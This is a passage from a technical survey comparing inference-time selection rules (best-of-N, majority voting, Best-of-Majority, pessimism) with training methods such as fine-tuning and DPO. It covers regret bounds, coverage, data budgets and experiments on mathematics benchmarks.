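- The smallest of them is no larger than their average, 4C · ε²/k. The reward model therefore overrates at least one submitted answer by no more than 2√(C · ε²/k).
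- That answer's score is at least 1 − ε_right, so its true reward is at least 1 − ε_right − 2√(C · ε²/k).

Adding the chance of a bad filter gives

regret ≤ ε_right + 2√(C · ε²/k) + 5C · e^(−N/(32C))

Setting N = 16C · ln(kC/ε²) makes the last term the same order as the middle one. For the running example with k = 1, that is about 9,600 samples. Up to logarithmic factors, the required N is proportional to C, as it is for best-of-N with one submission.

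The bound is loose in the running example. Even with unlimited samples, it is 0.34 for one submission and 0.18 for ten, while the true regret is zero in both cases.

### The matching lower bound

No selection rule can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor when C ≥ 2k. Di and colleagues prove this with 2k answers that each have probability 1/C and a score of 1. One is truly worth 1, and each of the others is worth less by

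√(C · ε²/(2k − 1))

Any of the 2k answers could be the best one, and neither the scores nor the frequencies can be used to identify it. The k submissions miss the best answer in at least half of the 2k cases, so the average regret is at least half the gap, which shrinks like 1/√k.

A second construction shows that ε_right is also unavoidable. It again has 2k equally likely answers, now all scored 1 − ε_right. This score is correct for every answer except the best one, which is worth 1. The regret is at least ε_right/2 for every k ≤ C/2. Extra submissions protect against overrated answers, but they do not help much if the reward model scores the best answer no higher than many good ones.

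Beyond this range, the reward model eventually stops affecting which answers are submitted. At most 66 answers can each make up at least 1.5% of a pool, so in the running example Best-of-Majority with k = 66 submits every answer that passes the filter.

Both constructions use answers that are worth nearly as much as the best one. Yet Di and colleagues justify the assumption of a single best answer with mathematics problems, where wrong answers are normally worth nothing. Their proof implies a stronger result for such problems. Once the filter is good, Best-of-Majority can fail only if k wrong answers, each with probability at least 1/(4C), score at least 1 − ε_right. These would contribute at least k · (1 − ε_right)²/(4C) to the squared reward error. Failure is therefore impossible with a good filter if

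k > 4C · ε²/(1 − ε_right)²

In the running example, the right-hand side is 0.07, so one submission is enough. A moderate ε_right therefore leaves no permanent regret on right-or-wrong tasks. ε_right matters more for programs that can earn partial credit and for written answers scored on a scale.

The 1/√k rate applies to selection with a flawed scorer. For learning from demonstrations, *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) proves a bound that shrinks like 1/ln k instead.

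### Best-of-N can also reach the 1/√k rate

The lower bound for best-of-N does not settle whether the regret of best-of-N falls like 1/√k when N is well chosen. Di and colleagues could not derive this rate from the single-answer proof by Huang and colleagues, and they conjectured that such a guarantee may not exist. Sriraman and Block later proved that best-of-N is nearly optimal for win rate, but only when one answer is submitted.

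The averaging step in the proof for Best-of-Majority settles the question, apart from a logarithm. Suppose the pool contains the right answer but best-of-N does not submit it. The k submitted answers then all score at least 1 − ε_right. The smallest of their squared errors is at most 1/k times the sum of the squared errors over all N samples, and this sum is N · ε² on average. Adding the chance that the pool lacks the right answer gives

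regret ≤ (1 − 1/C)^N + ε_right + √(N · ε²/k)

If C · ε² is small compared with k, we can choose N = ½ · C · ln(k/(C · ε²)). The first term is then at most √(C · ε²/k), and the last term is larger than this only by a factor of the square root of a logarithm. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N therefore matches the lower bound that holds for all procedures, up to that factor. For the running example with k = 2 and N = 200, the bound is 0.29 and the true regret is 0.02.

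The advantage of Best-of-Majority therefore lies in large pools. The last term of the best-of-N bound grows with N, and the earlier lower bound shows that the regret itself can grow too. With Best-of-Majority, a developer can keep adding samples without this growth in regret if the threshold is set correctly.

### Two meanings of scaling-monotonic

For Huang and colleagues, scaling-monotonic means that a regret bound holds for every sufficiently large N. Di and colleagues define the term formally. For a fixed prompt, k and C, a procedure is scaling-monotonic if every target δ > 0 has a reward error ε₀ and a pool size N₀ such that

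regret < δ for every N ≥ N₀ and every problem with ε ≤ ε₀

The same ε₀ has to work for all larger pools. Best-of-N does not meet this requirement because, however small ε₀ is, some problems have constant regret once N reaches about k/ε₀². Majority voting does not meet it even with ε = 0. Best-of-Majority meets it because every term in its bound goes to zero as ε shrinks and N grows.

Inference-time pessimism with a fixed β meets the looser definition but not the formal one. It can spread probability over several good answers even when every score is correct, and a better reward model or more samples can't remove the resulting regret. The developer has to lower β to meet a stricter target.

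Both definitions rule out lasting damage from a large pool, but they allow accuracy to drop temporarily as samples are added. In the running example, Best-of-Majority with a threshold of 0.015 is 76% accurate at N = 200 and 57% accurate at N = 201. Accuracy drops because 1.5% of 201 is slightly more than three, so an answer needs four copies instead of three to meet the threshold.

### Choosing the threshold and grouping answers

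The threshold depends on C, which a developer does not normally know. If α is higher than the right answer's probability, that answer is almost certain to be removed when the pool is large. With α = 0.03, accuracy in the running example goes to zero as N grows. If α is below 0.0001, the flawed answer passes as well. With unlimited samples, any α between 0.0001 and the right answer's probability works, a 200-fold range.

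Using a single threshold for many prompts is riskier, because the correct answer to a hard problem may be as rare as a flawed answer to an easy one. In Di and colleagues' experiments, higher thresholds could help when k was small but hurt when k was large, because they sometimes removed correct answers that would otherwise have been among the k submitted.

A gradual penalty avoids the sharp cut-off. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) describes a method that groups solutions by final answer, averages the scores in each group, and subtracts a penalty that is larger for smaller groups. If a verifier scores each solution once, the penalty for a group of n solutions is a chosen weight times ln N/(n + 1).

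If the N = 1,000 samples in the running example include 20 copies of the right answer, 300 of the most common wrong answer and one of the flawed answer, the right answer wins for any weight between about 0.03 and 2.9. Unlike the threshold, this rule lets a rare answer win if its score is high enough.

All these methods need answers that repeat. Two solutions to a mathematics problem rarely use the same words, so Di and colleagues extract the final result from each solution and group solutions whose results are mathematically equivalent. They give each group the average score of its solutions.

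Programs need a different test for whether two answers are the same. The o1-ioi procedure ran its programs on 256 random inputs per subtask and grouped them by their outputs. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) also groups programs, then submits one at a time, rotating through the top-ranked groups. Such groups can mix programs that behave differently, because programs that agree on every test input may differ on others. Essays and advice have no comparable test, and a count of similar texts depends on the definition of similarity.

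Several right answers cause another problem, because they divide the votes. Suppose the running example had 20 different right answers, each with probability 0.001, instead of one with probability 0.02. In a large pool, a threshold of 0.015 would remove them all. Best-of-N would be unaffected if each had the same score as the original right answer. Di and colleagues leave the case of several best answers to future work.

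The best way to choose the k submissions also depends on whether more than one answer can be right. If only one can, the chance that a set contains it is the sum of the individual chances, so the best choice is the k most likely answers. If several can, two high-scoring programs may share a mistake, in which case submitting both wastes an attempt. *Direct Pass@k Optimization for Thought Pruning* (2026) builds the set one attempt at a time, each time adding the attempt that most increases the estimated chance of at least one success. As is standard for such greedy methods, the set is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible value of that estimate.

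### When k submissions are possible in practice

The regret formula is based on the best submission, so it describes a real use only if something or someone can recognise that submission. Programming contests allow this because a judge runs every submitted program. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) already measured success this way under the name n@k, where the letters are reversed, so n is the number of submissions and k the number of samples. Its procedure first discards programs that fail the example tests in the problem statement.

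The selection rule matters less when more answers may be submitted. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that, for the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest, a model generated up to 1,000 programs per problem and its developers submitted them after initial filtering. The model solved 10 of 12 problems, eight of them within 100 submissions. When this many submissions are allowed, the judge does much of the selecting, and the result is closer to pass@N than to best-of-N.

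If a proof checker or a complete set of tests runs quickly, a program can check all N answers and return one that passes. A limit on k matters when checks are scarce or slow, for example when a test suite takes hours or an engineer has to examine each design.

A person can also judge the answers, as when a programmer tries several suggested fixes. But someone given three conflicting pieces of medical advice may be unable to tell which is right, and may be worse off than with one good answer.

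Without such a judge, pass@k measures only what the base model could deliver with perfect selection. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a pass@80 of 91.67% in one example from competition mathematics. Selecting the answer with the highest average log-probability per token gave an accuracy of 65.83% with 80 samples, down from 75.56% with one.

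## Theory comparing selection with training: data, samples and reward queries

The bounds so far take the reward model as given and count only the answers sampled for each prompt. A comparison with training must also count the data used to fit the reward model, and must weigh the one-off computation of training against the extra computation that best-of-N needs for every prompt.

### Three budgets

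The costs fall into three budgets: labelled data, generated answers and calls to the reward model. Besides policy optimisation, two other training methods are common. Supervised fine-tuning uses demonstrations, which are good answers to example prompts, and raises the probability of each demonstrated token given the tokens before it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from comparisons but skips the reward model. It uses the formula from the derivation of the tilted policy, r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/p(y)) + β ln Z. The term β ln Z cancels in the difference between two rewards, so the Bradley–Terry model becomes

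Probability that a person prefers y to y′ = σ(β ln(π(y)/p(y)) − β ln(π(y′)/p(y′)))

DPO adjusts the language model π directly to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

| Method | Labelled data | Answers generated before deployment | Reward-model calls before deployment | Answers generated per user prompt | Reward-model calls per user prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Comparisons or right/wrong labels | Those that people or checkers label | None | N | N |
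| Policy optimisation | Comparisons or right/wrong labels | The labelled ones, plus every answer tried in training | One per answer tried in training | 1 | None |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations | None | None | 1 | None |
| Direct preference optimisation | Comparisons | Those that people compare | None | 1 | None |

Best-of-N and policy optimisation can use the same reward model, so the choice between them need not change the labelling budget. In their survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback, Liu and colleagues note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers, as preference labelling requires, than to write an ideal one as a demonstration.

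Training pays for itself once the model has answered enough prompts. If g is the cost of generating an answer and s the cost of scoring one, then

break-even number of prompts = training cost / ((N − 1) · g + N · s)

The formula has N − 1 because the trained model also generates one answer. Suppose that scoring an answer takes a fifth as much compute as generating it, and that updating the weights on it takes twice as much. A training run that generates and scores a million answers then uses as much compute as generating 3.2 million. Training uses less total compute than best-of-4 after about 842,000 prompts, and less than best-of-200 after about 13,400.

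This calculation assumes that both methods give equally good answers and share a reward model. For supervised fine-tuning, the training cost increases by the cost of the demonstrations and decreases by the cost of the reward model, which is no longer needed.

### Fine-tuning and best-of-N on bit strings

Somerstep, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, compare how much supervised fine-tuning and best-of-N learn from the same number of examples. In their simplified setting, an answer is a string of m bits, and a model is a rule that determines each bit from the prompt and the bits before it. A target rule defines the right answer. Both methods choose from the same class of candidate rules and receive n examples:

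- Fine-tuning gets n prompts with the target's complete answers. It picks the rule that makes the fewest next-bit mistakes on them.
- Best-of-N gets n prompts, each with one answer from the base model and a label, right or wrong. Every candidate rule implies a reward function that accepts the answers agreeing with it. The method picks the reward function that best fits the labels, then uses it to select from N new answers.

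Grading checks either the whole string against the target's or only the final bit, as when a mathematics problem is marked by its final result. The base model gives an acceptable answer with probability at least γ on every prompt.

The bounds depend on the VC dimension d of the class, a standard measure of flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible combination of yes/no outputs. If the target is in the class, the error rates are at most of the following order, leaving out terms for the confidence level:

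| Grading | Supervised fine-tuning | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final bit counts | d · ln m / n | d · m · ln n / (γ · n) |
| The whole string must match | d · ln m / n | d · ln m · ln n / (γ · n) |

Lengthening the answers from 10 to 1,000 bits triples the bound for fine-tuning and, if only the final bit counts, multiplies the bound for best-of-N by 100. This linear growth is sometimes unavoidable. For any d and m, Somerstep and colleagues construct a problem on which best-of-N with fewer than d · m/2 examples has at least a 1 in 16 chance of an error rate of 1/256 or more, however large N is.

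The difference may arise because a demonstration reveals all m bits of a right answer, while a label gives a single yes or no about the result of m steps. The comparison counts each as one example, which favours fine-tuning if demonstrations cost more than labels. The best-of-N bound does not depend on length when the class is finite, because the logarithm of the number of rules replaces d · m.

Best-of-N needs more labels as well as more samples when the base model is weak. With γ = 0.02, as in the running example, the factor 1/γ is 50. The bound uses N = −ln n/ln(1 − γ), which is 456 for n = 10,000 labelled examples.

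The advantage can reverse when the target is outside the class. Suppose the target's answer is always 11, only the final bit counts, and the class contains two rules that both write 0 first. Rule A then writes the opposite of the previous bit, and rule B copies it. Fine-tuning tests each rule's second bit after the correct first bit, 1. Rule A gets both bits wrong and rule B only the first, so fine-tuning picks B. When B continues from its own first bit, it writes 00 and always fails, whereas A would write 01 and always succeed.

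The cause is teacher forcing, in which the model learns to continue correct text but later has to continue its own. Somerstep and colleagues prove that fine-tuning can fail in this way on every prompt, no matter how many demonstrations it gets, even though the class contains a rule that always succeeds.

Best-of-N avoids the problem here because it learns from complete answers. The reward function of rule A accepts answers that end in 1, which fits every label. In other cases even the best reward function in the class may misjudge a share κ of the base model's answers. Best-of-N can then fail only if the pool contains no right answer or at least one misjudged answer, so

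error rate ≤ (1 − γ)^N + N · κ

In the running example, the only harmful mistake is in the score of the flawed answer, which has probability 0.0001. With κ = 0.0001 and N = 263, the bound is 3.1%, which is almost exactly the true regret and far below the bound based on squared error.

Best-of-N can also do better when the target is in the class but the demonstrations are noisy. Suppose every demonstration ends in the right bit, but the earlier bits vary at random. Fine-tuning gives each bit equal weight, so noise in bits that do not affect the grade can hide the difference between a good rule and a bad one. For some finite classes, fine-tuning with fewer than ½ · m · log(number of rules) demonstrations has at least a 25% chance of choosing a rule that is right only half the time. The best-of-N bound for finite classes does not depend on length. With enough demonstrations, fine-tuning succeeds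 if the target makes clearly fewer next-bit mistakes than every other rule, but the known upper and lower bounds on the data it needs are far apart.

Somerstep and colleagues recommend fine-tuning when the model class is rich enough to reproduce the target, especially for long answers, and best-of-N otherwise. Their results do not cover reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own complete answers, so it avoids the mismatch between training and generation that teacher forcing creates, but like best-of-N it relies on a learned reward.

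### Chi-squared preference optimisation

For training on comparisons, there is a regret bound of the same form as the one for inference-time pessimism. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, obtain it by changing one line of DPO. Where DPO uses ln(π(y)/p(y)), their chi-squared preference optimisation uses

π(y)/p(y) + ln(π(y)/p(y))

The added ratio penalises the chi-squared divergence from the base model. The logarithm is still needed because a pure chi-squared penalty can reduce an answer's probability to zero, where the formula that links rewards to probabilities no longer holds. The logarithm can have any positive weight without changing the guarantee.

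Up to constants, the bound is

regret ≤ √(C · E) + β · C + E/β

For a fixed range of rewards, E is proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidate models, divided by the number of comparisons n. With the best β, the training bound is of order √(C · E), while the bound for pessimism is of order √(C · ε²), where ε² is the squared reward error. Huang and colleagues note in their paper on pessimism that their analysis follows the same reasoning as the analysis of training.

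Selecting among sampled responses at inference, instead of training the policy, still requires a good reward model. If squared reward error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons, halving the guaranteed regret takes four times as many comparisons with either method.

Ordinary DPO and PPO have weaker guarantees, which depend on the largest coverage coefficient of any policy that training might produce. In the running example, the comparator has a coverage coefficient of 50, but a policy that always returns the flawed answer has one of 10,000. Using 10,000 instead of 50 makes √(C · E) 14 times as large. The chi-squared penalty strongly discourages such a policy, as it does in inference-time pessimism.

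Another difficulty for both routes is that the best β depends on the unknown coverage coefficient C. A developer who sets β from the amount of data alone gets a guarantee that scales with C instead of √C, which is about seven times worse when C = 50.

The training guarantee assumes that some model in the class can represent the optimal policy for all prompts at once. Pessimism does not change the model's weights and does not need this assumption, but it must sample on the order of √C/ε answers for every prompt.

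The separate reward model that best-of-N needs can be an advantage. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou et al., 2025) compares DPO with policy optimisation against a learned reward model. With unlimited data, policy optimisation does at least as well as DPO if the reward model can represent the true reward but the language model cannot represent the optimal policy. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as policy optimisation.

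They argue that the language model usually has a harder task than the reward model. At each token, an optimal policy must account for how the rest of the answer might turn out, while a reward model only has to score the finished text. This may explain why small reward models are often good enough. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, had 175 billion parameters, while its reward model had 6 billion.

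For the limited-data setting, Shi and colleagues construct a task with d features, of which only h matter. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity achieves an error of √(h ln(d)/n), up to logarithmic factors. For d = 10,000, h = 10 and n = 20,000, the bounds are 0.5 and 0.07, ignoring constants. But the DPO bound shrinks faster as n grows, and beyond about 1.1 million comparisons in this example, the bounds no longer show an advantage for the reward model.

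### Learning the reward from scratch

Most theory of best-of-N starts with a reward model of a given accuracy. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) starts with labelled data alone. It assumes that every answer is either good or bad, that the true reward function belongs to a known class, and that the base model gives a good answer with probability at least γ. Each training example consists of a prompt and N labelled answers from the base model. For a new prompt, the method receives N unlabelled answers and must return a good one with probability at least 1 − ε.

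The pool must first contain a good answer. The chance that it does not is at most (1 − γ)^N, which is below e^(−γN), so it is enough to have

N ≥ (1/γ) · ln(1/ε)

For γ = 0.02 and ε = 0.01, this is about 230 answers. The full guarantee must also allow for mistakes in selection, so half of ε goes to each kind of failure, which raises the number to 265.

The labels must also contain enough information to pick out a good answer. Hanneke and colleagues show that a finite amount of data is enough, for every γ and ε, exactly when the class's alignment dimension is finite. This dimension is the largest d for which there is a set of d cases, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, such that every way of naming one answer good and the other bad in each case matches some reward function in the class.

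This is easier than learning the whole reward function. Suppose every prompt has two possible answers. The first is always good, and whether the second is good varies unpredictably from prompt to prompt. The VC dimension is infinite, and no finite number of labels is enough to predict whether the second answer is good on a new prompt. But the alignment dimension is zero, because the second answer is never good when the first is bad. A learner can succeed without any labels by returning the first answer if it is in the pool and otherwise the second, which must then be good if the pool contains any good answer.

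A reward function that merely fits the training labels may accept both answers on a new prompt, or only the second. Best-of-N could then return a bad answer even when the pool contains a good one.

Hanneke and colleagues therefore learn to compare answers instead of scoring them. Their method takes one pair of answers from each training example, discards pairs in which both are good or both bad, and learns to recognise the good answer in the rest. For a new prompt, it compares every pair in the pool and returns the answer with the most wins. If it correctly judges every pair of one good and one bad answer, each good answer beats all the bad ones, while a bad answer can beat only other bad ones and so always has fewer wins than any good one.

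The guarantee requires a lot of training data. A pool of 265 answers has nearly 35,000 pairs, and the proof requires the comparator to judge every mixed pair (one good answer and one bad) correctly in 99.5% of pools. The comparator can therefore err on only about one random pair in 7 million. The number of training examples grows like N²/ε times the alignment dimension, and N²/ε alone is 7 million here. If the base model gives good answers exactly 2% of the time, only 4% of the training pairs are mixed and therefore useful.

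Another example from Hanneke and colleagues rules out every method that learns a good/bad reward function in advance and then optimises it. The possible answers are numbered, and all answers up to an unknown cut-off, which varies by prompt, are good. The base model gives only the two answers on either side of the cut-off. No reward function learned in advance can locate the cut-off, but the lower-numbered answer in the pool is always good. Best-of-N with graded scores can still succeed here, because a score that falls as the number rises would select the correct answer. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether graded scores are enough in general.

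*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies the same kind of problem with demonstrations instead of labels. It assumes the reward function belongs to a finite class and allows the demonstrator to choose among the correct answers in any way.

Supervised fine-tuning can fail under this assumption. Suppose a prompt has 200 possible answers, of which the true reward function accepts 101 and a false candidate accepts 100. They share a single answer, which the demonstrator always gives. Fine-tuning chooses between two models, each of which picks uniformly at random from the answers one reward function accepts. The model for the false function gives the demonstrated answer with probability 1/100, and the model for the true function gives it with probability 1/101. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the model for the false function, which is right only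 1% of the time, and more demonstrations do not help.

The method of Joshi and colleagues succeeds because it looks for an answer that many plausible reward functions accept. It starts by giving every candidate reward function equal weight and then handles the training prompts in order:

1. Give the answer whose accepting reward functions have the largest total weight.
2. See the demonstration, and drop every reward function that rejects it.
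3. Double the weight of each remaining function that rejects the method's own answer.

The total weight never increases, while the weight of the true reward function doubles with each mistake. The number of mistakes is therefore at most log₂ of the number of candidates, or 19 for a million candidates.

If the method may submit k answers and needs only one to be right, it can multiply weights by k + 1 instead of 2. The limit on mistakes becomes

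log_(k+1)(number of candidate reward functions)

For a million candidates, that is 9 mistakes with three submissions and 4 with fifteen. The number of demonstrations needed falls at the same logarithmic rate, apart from a term for the confidence level. Joshi and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The method chooses its k answers jointly, aiming each at reward functions under which all the earlier ones fail, so k independent samples from a model may not give this saving. The proof also requires every demonstration to be optimal, and it is unknown whether the saving holds otherwise.

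These bounds show how data requirements grow, but they don't predict how much data is needed in practice. Joshi and colleagues take the logarithm of the class size to be up to 32 bits per parameter. For a reward model with a billion parameters, the guarantee would then require tens of billions of demonstrations, and the method would have to keep a weight for every possible setting of those parameters.

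### Coverage as a shared limit

Even a perfect reward model cannot select an answer that the base model never produces. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this limit with the coverage profile:

Cov_N = share of the comparator's answers for which q(y)/p(y) is at least N

For an error-free reward that is either 0 or 1, they show that a small coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to do well with about N samples. The profile, Cov_M, is closely related to the E_M divergence from the win-rate bounds, with E_M ≤ Cov_M ≤ 2E_(M/2). In the running example, the profile is 1 up to N = 50 and 0 beyond that.

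Developers usually judge a base model by how well it predicts the next token, which is a poor guide to coverage. If KL is the divergence of the base model from the data distribution over whole answers, then

Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e)

If the divergence is 1 nat, N must reach about 60,000 before the bound falls to 10%. Divergence usually grows with answer length, so the formula suggests that long answers would need impossibly large pools.

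Coverage is often much better than the KL divergence suggests. Suppose one answer in 1,000 in the data distribution is of a rare type, and a model is trained on 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that none of the examples is of the rare type, and a maximum-likelihood model may then give that type probability zero. This makes the KL divergence infinite, even though the model misses only 0.1% of answers. Chen and colleagues' main theorem on coverage shows that next-token training can achieve good coverage without the dependence on sequence length that affects the KL divergence.

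In an experiment on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence improved throughout training while coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage also predicted pass@N better than the KL divergence did when N was large. The base model with the lowest prediction loss may therefore not be the best one for repeated sampling. Reinforcement learning is also expected to need some form of coverage, but the theory for it is less complete.

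Training a model to imitate best-of-N does not remove this limit. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) analyses a procedure called sharpening, which draws N answers to each of n training prompts and fine-tunes the model on the best answer to each. In the main analysis, the best answer is the one the base model gives the highest probability, so the procedure needs no labels or separate reward model. It improves accuracy only if likely answers tend to be right.

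Here C is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the base model's probability of its most likely answer. To succeed on all but a share ε of prompts, the procedure needs N of order C/ε, ignoring a logarithm. N has to be larger than C because some prompts may have much worse coverage than the average. The total number of generated answers must grow at least like

C · ln(number of candidate models)/ε²

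up to logarithms, for any method that only samples from the base model and evaluates probabilities, with the same number of draws for each prompt. Varying the number of draws by prompt can reduce the 1/ε² to 1/ε.

Imitation thus moves the compute used for sampling from deployment to training. If generation and scoring use most of the training compute, the break-even formula implies that the developer recovers that compute after answering slightly more than n user prompts, where n is the number of training prompts. This assumes that the model learns to imitate best-of-N well. It is enough for the model to give the best answer a probability above ½, because choosing the most likely token at each step is then guaranteed to produce it.

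### What online training can add

In online training, the model generates new answers as it learns, whereas a fixed pool always comes from the same base model. Suppose a solution has five steps, and the base model gets each one right 2% of the time if the earlier steps are right. A complete solution then has probability 0.02⁵, so a pool would need about 312 million samples on average to contain one. If the reward gives credit for each correct step, training can make the first step common, then the second, and so on. Each stage needs only about 50 draws on average for its first success.

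This requires rewards for partial progress. If the reward checks only the final answer, almost every attempt scores zero and training has little to reinforce. A search that selects after each step could also use these rewards without training, but it would have to repeat the search for every prompt.

With training, a model can also apply what it learns from one prompt to another. The sharpening paper by Huang and colleagues analyses a version of reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unfamiliar answers. The guarantee for this method replaces the coverage coefficient, which can grow exponentially with answer length, with a measure of how well results on answers already tried predict the value of others. This can be a large improvement, but in the worst case the new measure is as large as the coverage bound.

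Limiting the number of samples does not guarantee that the computation is practical, because finding promising answers to try can be hard. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), by Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, develops a framework for studying the base model's role in exploration. Somerstep and colleagues point out that the base model's ability is again important there.

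Online training can also improve the reward model if people label the new answers. Huang and colleagues, in their work on chi-squared preference optimisation, note that such feedback can reduce overoptimisation but is often costly to collect. Shi and colleagues show that an online version of DPO can outperform both ordinary DPO and training with a separate reward model when the language model and the reward model are limited in equivalent ways. If only the language model is too limited, online DPO can still do worse than training with a separate reward model.

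In the running example, a labeller who checks random answers from the base model would need 10,000 on average to find the flawed one. Best-of-1,000 returns the flawed answer about 9.5% of the time, so a labeller who checks only the selected answers would find it after about 11. This approach needs fewer labels, but those 11 selections still require about 11,000 generated answers. It does not require changing the language model's weights.

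## Experiments comparing ways to select from the same samples

The bounds on selection describe the worst case for a given coverage and reward error, and in the running example they were often far too loose. Experiments can show how the rules behave with real reward models. In most experiments, researchers generate a large pool of answers to each prompt and score every answer with a reward model. They then draw random subsets of N answers, apply each selection rule to them, and check the chosen answers against a known solution. Generating the pool takes the most compute but happens only once, so testing another rule or another N takes little extra compute.

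Every rule selects from answers by the same base model with the same scores, so a difference in accuracy must come from the rule or from chance. These experiments do not test whether training would have worked better. The subsets also overlap, so repeating the draw does not average out all the chance variation in the original pool. If each subset contains 8,192 answers from a pool of 20,000, a single overrated answer appears in at least a third of them.

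### Best-of-N and pessimism at a large N

Huang and colleagues tested inference-time pessimism on three sets of questions:

- GSM8K, the school mathematics problems that Cobbe and colleagues published with their verifiers
- 512 competition problems from a collection called MATH
- about 200 college-level multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry from the MMLU benchmark

The experiments used small open models to generate about 20,000 answers per prompt, with each result averaged over 50 subsets. For N = 8,192, the table shows the change in GSM8K accuracy relative to a single answer from the base model.

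| Reward model (parameters) | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism | Mistral-7B, best-of-N | Mistral-7B, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | +0.9% | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ArmoRM (8 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

These changes are relative, so a 5.6% loss for a base model that is right 80% of the time lowers its accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. The standard errors are about 1% for Phi-3-Mini and 2% for Mistral-7B.

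With OASST, the weakest reward model, picking the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers gave worse results than taking the first one. Pessimism prevented this loss. The full results cover 44 combinations of base model, task and reward model. Pessimism did better in 20 of the 22 that used one of the two smaller reward models, and best-of-N did better in 14 of the 22 that used one of the two larger ones. Many of these differences are smaller than the standard error, especially on MMLU.

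The comparison gives pessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues used the best β they found for it but a single large N for best-of-N. Best-of-N with N = 1 is the same as the base model, so with the best N its accuracy would not have fallen below the base model's. For Phi-3-Mini with OASST, its change in accuracy would then have been at least 0%, compared with 0.9% (standard error 0.9%) for pessimism. Huang and colleagues also find that the two rules perform similarly when N is well chosen.

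Their theory predicts this similarity for right-or-wrong tasks. They expect a larger gap under finer grading, such as checking every step of a proof. A small trial on 128 open-ended prompts, with another language model as judge, was too noisy to show whether the rules differ.

The experiment supports the claim that pessimism is safer when N is large and the reward model is poor. Pessimism lost less accuracy than best-of-N over a fairly wide range of β, but β usually had to be tuned to avoid overoptimisation entirely.

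Pessimism can also reduce performance when the reward model is good, as the Mistral-7B result with ArmoRM shows. A small enough β would in principle have avoided this loss by giving only the top answer a positive weight. The procedure would then have returned the same answer as best-of-N, because the experiment used the same N answers to set the threshold λ and to make the selection, and fell back on best-of-N if the rejection step accepted nothing. The values of β in the experiment were evidently not that small.

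### Why the bounds were too pessimistic

The regret bound for best-of-N includes the term √(N · ε²), where ε² is the squared reward error. Regret cannot exceed 1, but at N = 8,192 this term exceeds 1 unless ε² is below about 0.00012. If a reward model's scores are typically off by 0.1, ε² is 0.01 and the term is about 9, so the bound does not rule out complete failure. Yet best-of-8,192 beat the base model in all 33 combinations with the three larger reward models, though it did worse than the base model in nine of the 11 combinations with OASST.

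The prediction would still have failed if error were measured by pairs, as Sriraman and Block do. Their bound includes N · ε_pw, which also exceeds 1 unless the reward model misjudges fewer than about one pair in 8,192. Both bounds allow for mistakes being concentrated among the few highest-scoring answers, but real reward models can be wrong quite often and still give their highest scores mostly to right answers.

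Huang and colleagues plotted the scores for one GSM8K prompt to see whether this happens. Under ArmoRM, the highest-scoring wrong answer scored below the highest-scoring right answer. A large enough pool would therefore always give a right answer on that prompt, regardless of ArmoRM's average error. They conclude that their assumptions may be too pessimistic in such cases. One prompt is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the gains with ArmoRM in the table.

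The bounds were better at predicting the direction of change. With OASST on GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while its reward score kept rising. Accuracy did not fall in this way under pessimism with a well-chosen β.

### Voting, best-of-N and Best-of-Majority

Di and colleagues compared Best-of-Majority with the two rules it combines. They sampled 500 solutions from Qwen3-4B for each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and scored them with AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model trained on mathematics. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when each rule is allowed k different answers.

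| Rule | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 83.6 | 87.2 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| Majority voting | 86.4 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| Best-of-Majority, threshold 0.005 | 86.8 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| Best-of-Majority, threshold 0.015 | 87.4 | 88.8 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 89.8 |

With one submission, Best-of-Majority at its best threshold solved 19 more problems than best-of-N but only five more than majority voting. That threshold, 0.015, was the best of five on the same test problems, which biases the result upward. At 0.005 Best-of-Majority led majority voting by two problems, and at 0.003 it trailed by two. Even if the two methods had differed on only five problems and Best-of-Majority had solved all five, a split that uneven would happen by chance 6% of the time. On these problems, the results give good reason to use an answer's frequency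 as well as its score, but little reason to prefer Best-of-Majority to majority voting.

The differences nearly disappeared with more submissions, as the theory predicts. With the threshold of 0.005, the lead over best-of-N fell from 16 problems at k = 1 to one at k = 10, whereas a decline proportional to 1/√k would have left a lead of five. The faster decline is plausible for right-or-wrong tasks, where failure can become impossible at large enough k if the reward error is limited, but the numbers are too small to establish a rate.

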